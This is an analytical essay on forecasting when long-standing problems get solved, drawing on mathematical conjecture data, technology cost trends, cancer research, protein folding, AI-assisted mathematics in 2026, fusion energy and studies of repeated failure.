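The optimist and the sceptic of 1971 started with very different guesses about how long a general cure would take, and their estimates have only partly converged in the 55 years since. To choose between such guesses, a forecaster needs a record of when people took up and solved other hard problems. Mathematics has one of the few usable records, because mathematicians state their problems exactly and usually agree on whether somebody has solved one.

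### Mathematical conjectures

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think may be true but haven't proved. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the conjectures it could find on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed each one and when, if ever, they resolved it. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the share still open falls by half about every 117 years.

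Leaving out the open conjectures would have made the typical wait look too short. AI Impacts therefore used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard statistical method that counts each open conjecture for as long as it has been open. Suppose mathematicians prove one of ten conjectures 20 years after it was posed, so 90% are still open. Five others are unproven but were posed between 20 and 60 years ago, so they drop out of the calculation before the 60-year mark. If mathematicians prove one of the remaining four at 60 years, the estimated share still open falls to three quarters of 90%, or 67.5%.

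A half-life of 117 years means that mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 open conjectures each year. The data fit an exponential curve closely, so this rate is about the same however long a conjecture has been open. If the fit is right, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years has the same chance of being resolved in the next decade, about 6%, as one posed 20 years ago.

That is surprising, because conjectures surely differ in difficulty, and the yearly rate should drop as mathematicians solve the easy ones. A likely explanation is that the number of mathematicians has grown enough to offset this. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the conjecture data as evidence that each doubling of effort brings roughly the same amount of progress. If mathematics grows by 4% a year, which Davidson considers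 typical of research fields, its total effort doubles about every 18 years. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would then solve about 10% of open conjectures per doubling. This fits the law of logarithmic returns. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt shows that the law holds approximately whether researchers take the easiest problem first or work on all of them at once.

So the constant yearly rate may depend on the constant growth of mathematics. If mathematics had stopped growing in 1900, old conjectures would probably look much harder today than new ones. The data also end in 2020, before AI began to prove famous conjectures.

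Bergal lists several biases in the sample, and they don't all skew the estimate in the same direction. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody eventually proved it, which would make the typical wait look too short. But especially hard conjectures also become more famous, which would make it look too long. If someone proves a statement a month after a colleague suggests it, few people will remember that it was ever a conjecture. The figure of 117 years therefore describes problems that were hard enough to become well known. A general cure for cancer is also such a problem, although it has little else in common with a conjecture.

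### Four classes and their estimates

Davidson used the conjectures as one of four reference classes when he chose a first-trial probability for AGI. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his shorter account, also includes the weight he gives each class.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 on a conservative view, 1 in 50 on an optimistic one | Most |
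| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Some |
| Other major technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, he lists 11 successful efforts that took a median of 75 years. The shorter account describes some quick successes. For example, physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atomic bomb by 1945.

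There have been perhaps two transformative developments, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two events in 10,000 years would suggest a tiny yearly chance, but Davidson assumes that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress, which makes the chance much higher for a modern year. AGI would be only one possible transformative development, so its chance can't be higher than the chance that some transformative development occurs.

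He checks his method against the other technologies of 2020. Suppose researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies, and a forecaster gives each a 1 in 50 chance of being developed each year. She should then expect about two of them in the next decade. If that seems far too many, 1 in 50 is too high.

Davidson's range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 300, and he says that someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. The same figures can be tried on cancer, since a general cure is also a long-standing goal of a serious research field. After 55 years of failure, a first guess of 1 in 50 gives a 9% chance of success in the next ten years. A first guess of 1 in 300 gives 3%, and 1 in 3,000 gives 0.3%. All three guesses come from the class that Davidson trusts most, so people who agree on the class can still make very different forecasts.

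The median of 75 years also needs care, because it comes only from successes. Suppose 100 projects all began a century ago, and each had the same yearly chance of success as a mathematical conjecture. About 45 of them would have succeeded by now, after a median of 43 years. A historian who listed only those 45 would conclude that ambitious projects usually take about four decades, but the true median is 117 years. The list would leave out the unfinished projects and any that people abandoned and forgot. Davidson acknowledges this bias and tries to allow for it in his conservative estimate.

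Some of his reviewers suggested classes biased the other way, such as "crazy-hard ancient ambitions". Their examples included immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Of these, people have only managed to fly to the Moon, after wishing to for thousands of years.

One argument for using Davidson's class rather than the ancient ambitions is that researchers choose what to work on, and a serious field usually forms around a problem that somebody has some idea how to solve. The mathematician Richard Hamming, whom the forum essay quotes, said his colleagues at Bell Labs ignored time travel, teleportation and antigravity because "we do not have an attack". Cancer fits this pattern less well than the atomic bomb does. Governments fund cancer research mainly because cancer kills so many people, and they would have reason to fund it even if nobody had a promising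 plan.

### Do slow fields stay slow?

A technology's cost can keep falling for decades with no fixed endpoint, so a forecaster can ask whether slow progress in the past predicts slow progress later. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. Starting from a past year and using only the data available by then, they forecast later costs by assuming that the average of the five most recent yearly changes would continue. They compared the forecasts with the actual costs, then repeated the process from the next year. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

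Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, which is the technology's own rate of improvement, plus a random shock that never wears off. If K is the typical size of a shock, m the number of past changes used and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error of a forecast is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from shocks accumulating. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the underlying rate, and it soon becomes the larger term when the record is short. For a technology as erratic as solar panels, where K is 0.15, a 20-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 4.5 if it were based on five past changes, and 2.7 if it were based on 16. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate would typically be wrong by a factor of two.

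The real errors grew with time much as the simple formula predicts, although squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Forecasts also kept improving as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to the 16 years that they could test properly. If rates of improvement kept changing, the errors should have grown faster than the formula predicts, and old data should have been of little use. Their 53 technologies improved at very different rates, with transistor costs falling by about 40% a year and aluminium costs by 2%, and on the whole the slow ones stayed slow.

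This is good evidence that trends persist, but it comes from a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They chose which to drop using the whole record, even the years they later treated as unknown when testing their forecasts. They report that their basic results don't depend on which data they include. Still, they tested whether improving technologies keep improving, which is not quite the same as testing whether stalled ones stay stalled.

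Later work suggests that forecasts can err in the same direction for a whole group of technologies. The 2024 review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies that compared experts' forecasts with extrapolations from data. Every method tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

A steady trend can fade for a reason that is visible in advance, as the cost of wind power shows. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) split the cost of solar and wind power into components. Solar panels and the rest of a solar installation have each become about 12% cheaper every year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper every year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so they expect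 the price of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect solar power, which was more than ten times as expensive as wind in 1980, to reach about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050.

A forecaster can predict the cost of wind power better from its components than by extending the fall in the total. The same could be true in medicine if the search for new drugs became faster while trials took as long as ever.

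### Why some things improve slowly

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation for the differences in speed. It models a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. An engineer picks a component at random and changes it, which also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. She keeps the change only if the total cost of all the affected components falls.

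Suppose new costs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and every component already costs 0.1. A change that affects only one component has a 10% chance of being an improvement. If it affects three, their new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which has a 0.45% chance of happening. Connections between components therefore slow progress, and they slow it more as the design improves.

In the long run, the total cost is proportional to t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts, d is the number of components that each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1, halving the cost requires doubling the total number of attempts when each change affects one component, and multiplying it by eight when each change affects three.

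In real designs, some parts are connected to many others and some to only a few. McNerney and colleagues found that a single highly connected part can become a bottleneck. The other parts improve until nearly all the remaining cost lies in the bottleneck, which engineers rarely manage to improve. In simulations of such designs, the cost stays flat for long periods and then falls in a large step when the bottleneck improves. For these designs, we should expect a flat record whether the next big improvement is near or far away.

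Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the idea on 27 kinds of technology that improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They read patents to find words that inventors use when one part of a design interferes with another, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", then counted six of these words in the patents for each technology. Technologies whose patents used these words less tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the count was 0.56, which would account for roughly a third of the variation. Counting words is a crude way to measure a design, but the result is in the direction the model predicts.

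Basnet and Magee also describe an engineering reason for the difference. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep the parts from disturbing one another. Machines that handle a lot of power produce heat, vibration and other side effects, which engineers spend much of their effort controlling. By this standard the human body is a very unfavourable design, because its parts constantly affect one another and doctors can't rebuild it from separate modules.

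Most technologies improve more slowly than computer chips. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee sorted US patents into 1,757 technologies. Earlier work had measured improvement directly in only 30, so they estimated the rest from how central each technology's patents are in the citation network. The published estimates run from 2% to 216% a year, and more than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. The number of patents in an area was a poor predictor of how fast it improved.

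That last finding matters for the argument that adding people to a neglected field would speed it up. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* likewise found no link between the effort within a technology and its relative rate of improvement. The paper acknowledges that its measures of effort may have been poor, but suggests that technologies depend more on discoveries made elsewhere than on their own researchers. If so, a slow field could speed up without any change in its own budget, and its past progress would not predict this.

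None of this applies directly to cancer. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term performance in clinical medicine the way engineers measure the cost of a solar panel. The nearest equivalent is the cancer death rate, which rose until 1991 and then began to fall.

### Apollo, polio or old age

The forecast depends on which problems cancer is compared to. The campaigners chose the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and polio, but a pessimist could have chosen the other diseases of old age.

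| Cancer classed with | How long the earlier effort took | Forecast for cancer from 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 8 years, from President Kennedy's call for a landing to the landing | A cure in about 1979 |
| Polio | 17 years, from the founding of a national charity to the Salk vaccine | A cure or vaccine in about 1988 |
| Diseases of ageing | No general cure yet | Death rates that fall slowly, if at all |

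The diseases of ageing have turned out to be the best guide to cancer as a whole, because the cancer death rate has fallen more slowly since 1990 than the rate for heart disease but faster than the rate for neurological disorders. But nobody knew this in 1971, and the right comparison class is easy to recognise in hindsight. Polio is a better comparison for cervical cancer, whose main cause is also a virus. Virologists linked HPV to the disease in the early 1980s, and a vaccine followed in 2006.

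A single comparison can yield several forecasts, depending on the starting date. The Moon landing came 8 years after Kennedy's 1961 speech, 43 years after the first flight of a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and far longer after people first imagined it. By 1961 engineers understood the physics and had working rockets. Schmidt later said that in 1971, when the War on Cancer began, nobody knew what cancer was. If so, the years before 1926 would be a fairer comparison for cancer research than the years after 1961.

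In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson took up the common question of why a country that could land on the Moon couldn't fix its inner cities. In 2008 he and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, proposed three rules for recognising problems that technology can fix quickly, which ASU News summarises in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. The technology should capture most of what causes the problem. People should be able to tell without much argument whether it works. And researchers should already have a standard technique to improve.

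Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccines with the teaching of reading. A vaccine works in much the same way wherever a nurse gives it, even in a badly run health system. Anyone can see whether the disease has gone, and researchers have had a basic technique to improve for two centuries. Teachers have tried many ways to teach children to read, but none has replaced the others, and there is no compelling evidence that the methods have improved over a century.

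Apollo passes all three tests easily. In 1971 cancer as a whole did badly on at least two, because no treatment addressed the causes of most cancers and most had no standard technique to improve. Childhood leukaemia did better, because doctors already had drug combinations that worked for some patients. Judging whether a treatment works is easier, since researchers can count deaths in a trial, but even this can be disputed, as the long quarrel over survival rates shows. Sarewitz says that when a problem fails the tests, governments should present research on it as a search for basic knowledge that could succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing. Schmidt's letters came close to presenting cancer research this way, but the 1969 advertisement did not.

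The rules are more useful than the bare comparison with Apollo because they give reasons why two problems might take similar amounts of time, but they aren't reliable enough to settle a forecast. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that meeting the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the battery without a body of theory to explain it or a standard technique to start from.

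Almudi and colleagues nevertheless propose a scoring method in which experts rate a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule makes the total zero. Volta's research might well have scored zero. Such a method can help a government choose between projects, but it would miss some of the unexpected discoveries that end long waits.

### Choosing a class without choosing the answer

The case for the outside view is that detailed plans have a poor record. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. A planner can easily miss a step in a project, but the record of similar projects includes delays that nobody planned for.

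Critics of the outside view object that people can pick whichever record suits them. In the argument about cancer, one side could cite polio and the other heart disease, and both could claim to be taking the outside view. The same thing has happened in arguments about AI. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson compared advanced AI to the arrival of farming and industry, which had each sped up economic growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thought a machine able to improve its own design was too different for the comparison to show much. He later complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end a discussion, even though their opponents could name another class of cases.

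Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. Kitchen renovations and students' essays meet this condition, but the comparison between cancer and the Moon landing doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested in 2021 that people name the specific method they are using instead of saying "outside view", because the term had come to cover everything from careful statistics to loose analogies. That would help here, because "eight of ten neighbours waited more than three months" and "cancer is like polio" are both outside views, but the first is a count and the second is a guess about causes.

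Davidson addresses this by using several classes, including some that point to high probabilities and some that point to low ones, and weighting them by how well they fit. If the cases within a class differ a lot, or several classes fit about equally well, he also recommends holding the first guess less firmly, so that failures change it more. He says forecasters should then adjust the result for what they know about the problem itself.

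Forecasters can also use the record so far to decide how much weight to give each class. Suppose that in 1971 a forecaster gave equal weight to Apollo, polio and the diseases of ageing, with median waits of 8, 17 and 300 years (the last is a guess). She would have put the chance of a general cure for cancer within ten years at 32%. After 55 years without one, she should give about 10% of the weight to Apollo, 20% to polio and 70% to the diseases of ageing, and put the chance of a cure in the next ten years at about 6%.

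An enthusiast who had given Apollo a weight of 80%, and the other two classes 10% each, would have started at 49% and should now be at 9%. The two forecasters may still disagree about whether cancer was ever like the Moon landing, but that disagreement now makes little difference to their forecasts. After only five years of failure, they would have been at about 24% and 37%, and most of that gap would have come from the classes they had chosen.

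## How do long periods without a breakthrough end?

A forecaster who gives a general cure for cancer a 6% chance over the next decade, because 55 years have passed without one, assumes that the next decade will resemble the earlier ones. But a change, such as a new tool or a new kind of data, can end a long stall and make the old record a poor guide. Changes like these led to breakthroughs in protein structure prediction and on several famous problems in mathematics after decades of failure. Fusion power has not had such a breakthrough, although physicists have improved the quantity they use to measure progress about ten-thousandfold. In each case, it matters whether anyone could have noticed the change in time to revise a forecast.

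### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists have tried for half a century to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

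For each prediction, the judges calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, then average the four percentages. A prediction with 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% scores 65. John Moult, one of the contest's founders, considers a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins moved between roughly 30 and 40, with no lasting improvement. In 2018 a newcomer, DeepMind's AlphaFold, scored just under 60. In 2020 its successor scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all the proteins in that year's contest. Extending the earlier trend beyond 2016 would have given a forecast of about 40.

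Forecasters could have done better by looking at something other than the scores. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely. Positions that change together across related species are therefore likely to be neighbours. Biologists had this idea in the 1990s, but it worked well only after they had better statistics and far more sequences. The organisers of CASP also measured the share of predicted contacts that were real, which for the best team was 27% in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. So contact prediction, one ingredient of a solution, had improved a great deal by 2016, while predictions of the full shape still seemed stuck. A few reliable contacts leave many shapes possible, so the score rises quickly only once there are enough contacts to rule most of them out.

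The breakthrough also depended on data. DeepMind trained its system on protein shapes published by laboratories, which numbered a few thousand by the mid-1990s and about 170,000 by 2020. After the 2018 contest, a forecaster who expected another gain as large as that year's would have predicted a score in the high seventies for 2020. That would have been too low, but far closer than any forecast based on the plateau.

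AlphaFold predicts a protein's usual shape, a narrower achievement than the headlines suggested. It doesn't explain how the chain folds into that shape, and many proteins work by switching between shapes. In 2021 it gave confident positions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many stretches have no fixed shape. Later versions were better at predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules.

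### Erdős's problems

Mathematicians had less warning. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and few people had expected them to improve so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. But those problems had known answers. Earlier that year, four researchers had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, on 67 research problems. It slightly beat the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. In October Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question about optimisation that had been open for 42 years. He proved a simplified version in about 12 hours over three days, and the full result a few days later.

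Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left the best-known collection of open problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them online. In August 2026 he listed 565 as solved and 652 as open, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

Some of the problems listed as open on Bloom's site had already been solved. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had only found existing solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means he doesn't know of a solution (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running a model on 700 of the open problems. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so in most of these cases someone had solved the problem years earlier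 without the news spreading.

Progress on the unit distance problem had stalled. The problem asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Erdős made a conjecture about the answer in 1946. On 16 April 2026 Bloom included it in a list of top Erdős problems, partly to show that some of them had resisted serious study, as vzocca recounts in *A Discovery by Accident?* On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to the conjecture. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Most mathematicians had thought the conjecture was true, so they had probably spent more effort trying to prove it than looking for a counterexample.

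A problem's reputation for difficulty can also hinder attempts to solve it. Two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that a problem was unsolved. It got further when they prompted it to treat the problem as easier than it was.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theoretical computer scientists had treated long failure as evidence that success was impossible. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Some methods were faster than trying every choice, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant ε above zero,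 no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in time proportional to 2^(εn). According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), researchers went on to prove hundreds if not thousands of results that assumed it.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent still grows with n, but it becomes an ever smaller fraction of n. If we ignore constant factors, it is about 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13n for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

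A simpler refutation followed a month later, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Related hypotheses followed the same pattern. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and many researchers assumed that this takes roughly n² time. Claude found a faster algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) presented in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The following month, *3SUM Made Simpler* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm that avoids fast matrix multiplication.

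The same four researchers also refuted a hypothesis about how quickly one can find tightly linked groups in a network where each link joins three points instead of two. People had believed it partly because nobody had found a faster method, and its proposers wrote in 2018 that this was "not for lack of trying". Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, used AI to find two relatively short disproofs. One combines a family of matrices that mathematicians had studied since the 1920s with recent bounds on matrix multiplication, which build on a result from OpenAI. The older bounds would not have been good enough.

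Because these questions had resisted solution for so long, people inferred that a refutation would need deep new theory, if it was possible at all. Short proofs from mostly known parts show that it didn't. But a short proof can still take enormous effort to find. Suppose a few-page proof combines three ideas from a stock of 1,000 that experts already know, and no other combination of three works. There are about 166 million combinations to search. Chan and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that clever combinations of fairly simple techniques had eluded human researchers and may be easier to find with AI. The people who simplified the proofs also had a great advantage over earlier researchers, because they knew that the hypothesis was false and had a working argument to start from.

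Past attempts were weaker evidence than their number suggested, because a hundred researchers who all try the same few approaches learn little about the others. Researchers who believe a hypothesis also have more reason to build on it than to attack it. Ryan Williams of MIT was an exception. He told AFP that he was on record as a prominent sceptic and felt vindicated, whereas Paturi was surprised (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*). Doubting a hypothesis is easier, though, than predicting when it will be disproved.

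The refutations also changed less than their fame suggests. The new 3SUM algorithm runs in about n^1.9992 time, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% if we ignore constant factors. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that even after his improvements, Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best older ones on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with 2.6 billion digits. Brunner and colleagues show that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 survives and still supports many of the results that relied on the refuted one. So researchers settled the exact question they had asked, but large 3-SAT problems are as hard to solve in practice as before.

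### The Riemann hypothesis and the pace of 2026

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Their positions govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent checkers confirmed it the next day. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it, but he expects others to simplify it greatly.

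| Result in 2026 | Question open since | What people expected shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved (May) | 1946 | Most mathematicians thought it was true |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted (October) | 1999 | Most researchers relied on it, but Williams doubted it |
| Riemann hypothesis proved (November) | 1859 | Most mathematicians thought it was true, but that a proof was many years away |

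The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Expert forecasters had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%. (The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which has a $1 million prize.) A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

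There was some warning, because the gaps between major results had shrunk from months to weeks. OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May and ten more advances on 1 August, all on problems whose main result had not improved for at least a decade. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, the second Millennium problem ever solved (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In October it released 706 results at once and also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see that in his lifetime, but said that the proof used many ideas people had already toyed with (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

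None of this would have been likely if open conjectures had continued to be solved at the historical rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Six Millennium problems were open at the start of 2026. At that rate, and if the problems were independent, the chance of solving two or more within the year was about 1 in 2,000. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems from Erdős's list, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At the historical rate, about two of the 353 would be solved in a whole year.

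These comparisons have weaknesses. Erdős's problems vary widely in difficulty, and many are easier than the famous conjectures behind the historical rate. The problems also aren't independent. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) observes that several hypotheses in computer science were disproved within weeks, each by an algebraic algorithm. Companies also tend to announce only their successes. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten results in August but hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Selective announcement matters less for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as a test of AI long before anyone proved it.

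The historical rate could also hold for each doubling of total effort but not for each year. If each doubling settles about 10% of open problems, settling two out of six takes about four doublings, which would bring the total to sixteen times all the work mathematicians had done before. Two results are too few for a precise estimate, but they illustrate how a fixed yearly rate can fail when effort suddenly grows.

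### Fusion energy

Physicists want to generate power by fusing light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The fuel must be hot and dense and hold its heat for long enough. The triple product is the temperature times the density times the time over which the heat escapes. If it is high enough at a suitable temperature, the fusion heats its own fuel without outside help, which is called ignition. Samuel Wurzel and Scott Hsu collected the results of decades of experiments in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion* (2022).

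In tokamaks, which hold the fuel in a ring-shaped magnetic field, the best triple product rose about ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, doubling roughly every two years, about as fast as Moore's law. By then the best machines were within a small factor of ignition. In 1997 the JET tokamak in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. But the triple product record that the Japanese machine JT-60U set in 1996 still stood a quarter of a century later, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted ignition within a few years.

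The next step needed a much bigger machine. The partners in ITER, an international tokamak in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start it about ten years later. In 2024 they moved the start of full fusion experiments to 2039. Limited funding also helps explain the slow progress. In 1976 American planners set out several possible budgets and warned that the lowest might never lead to a practical reactor. Actual spending later fell below even that level.

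The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to compress a tiny capsule of fusion fuel. It missed its original goal of achieving ignition by 2012, then improved in large steps.

| Record shot | Fusion energy released | Energy released per unit of laser energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.055 megajoules | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 0.17 megajoules | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.35 megajoules | 0.7 |
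| December 2022 | 3.15 megajoules | 1.5 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 megajoules | 4.1 |

The jump in August 2021 came from a feedback effect. Once the fuel burns strongly enough, it heats itself and burns faster, so a small improvement in the capsule or the laser pulse can multiply the output. A physicist who knew this could expect a sudden rise near the threshold, although the output alone gave little sign of one before 2021.

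The 2022 shot produced more energy than it used only if one counts just the energy in the laser beams, a qualification that is often left out. The facility drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce 2 megajoules of laser light, so even the record shot of 2025 returned only about 3% of the energy the lasers consume. A power plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas the facility fires about once a day. As of 2026, no fusion machine supplies electricity to a grid.

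The triple product improved enormously while a fusion power plant remained out of reach, because a plant needs more than ignition. Its builders also have to make fuel, protect the walls from damage and sell electricity at a competitive price. A forecaster who tracks only the triple product has no information about these.

Magnetic fusion now has a new tool, because some companies build magnets from superconductors that tolerate much stronger fields. At a given ratio of fuel pressure to magnetic pressure, doubling the field raises the fusion power per cubic metre sixteenfold, so machines can be smaller and take less time to build. As of 2025, the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned a 2027 start for the first tokamak that uses these magnets and is designed to release more energy than its heating supplies.

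### How often does progress jump?

An earlier jump made these magnets possible. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury at 4 degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 the record temperature had risen to 23 degrees, a gain of about 0.3 degrees a year. In 1986 two researchers in Zurich reached about 35 degrees with a ceramic containing copper oxide, and within a year others reached 93 degrees with a related material. At the old pace, getting from 23 to 93 degrees would have taken more than 200 years.

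AI Impacts looked for such cases in 37 technological trends. Katja Grace's summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), lists ten sudden advances that were each clearly equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They include the superconductor of 1987, the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. The researchers also found 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

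Jumps of a century or more therefore happen, but rarely. The survey probably overstates their frequency, because the researchers looked for trends where they expected jumps. It also covers measures of performance, such as speed and explosive power, so we can't use it to estimate directly how often unsolved problems are suddenly solved. Many of the ten jumps came from a new method, which couldn't have been predicted from the earlier trend. For example, the telegraph carried messages across the Atlantic in minutes, which faster ships could not have done.

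### Repeated failures that end in success

The transatlantic telegraph cable is also an example of success after repeated failure. Engineers lost a cable in 1857 and several more in the summer of 1858 before one worked, and that one failed within weeks. Another broke in 1865. In 1866 they laid a cable that lasted, and they also recovered and completed the broken one. Each attempt had taught them something about the cable, the ship or the signals, though a count of failures in 1865 would have been discouraging.

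In *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Nature, 2019), Yian Yin, Yang Wang and colleagues tested whether such learning is visible in advance. They studied 776,721 research grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, 58,111 start-up companies and 170,350 terrorist attacks. They counted a grant application as a success if the agency funded it, a start-up if investors could sell it at a high price or float it on the stock market, and an attack if it killed somebody.

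Long runs of failure were more common than they would be if success were a matter of luck, so some people were evidently failing repeatedly without getting closer. Yin and colleagues explained this with a model in which every attempt has many parts, and after each failure a person either reuses an earlier version of a part or makes a new one. People who draw on enough of their past attempts keep the good parts, so each attempt takes less time and turns out better, while those who draw on too few keep starting again. In the model, a small difference in how many past attempts people draw on separates the two groups.

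The time before the nth new attempt shrinks for the first group as

Tₙ = T₁n^(−γ),

where T₁ is the first gap and γ measures how fast they learn. If the first gap is 12 months and γ is 0.5, the second is about 8.5 months and the fourth is 6. For the second group, the gaps stay about the same. In the data, people who eventually succeeded and people who eventually gave up made first attempts of similar quality, but the two groups had begun to diverge by the second attempt. The number of failures was therefore less informative than whether they came faster and got better.

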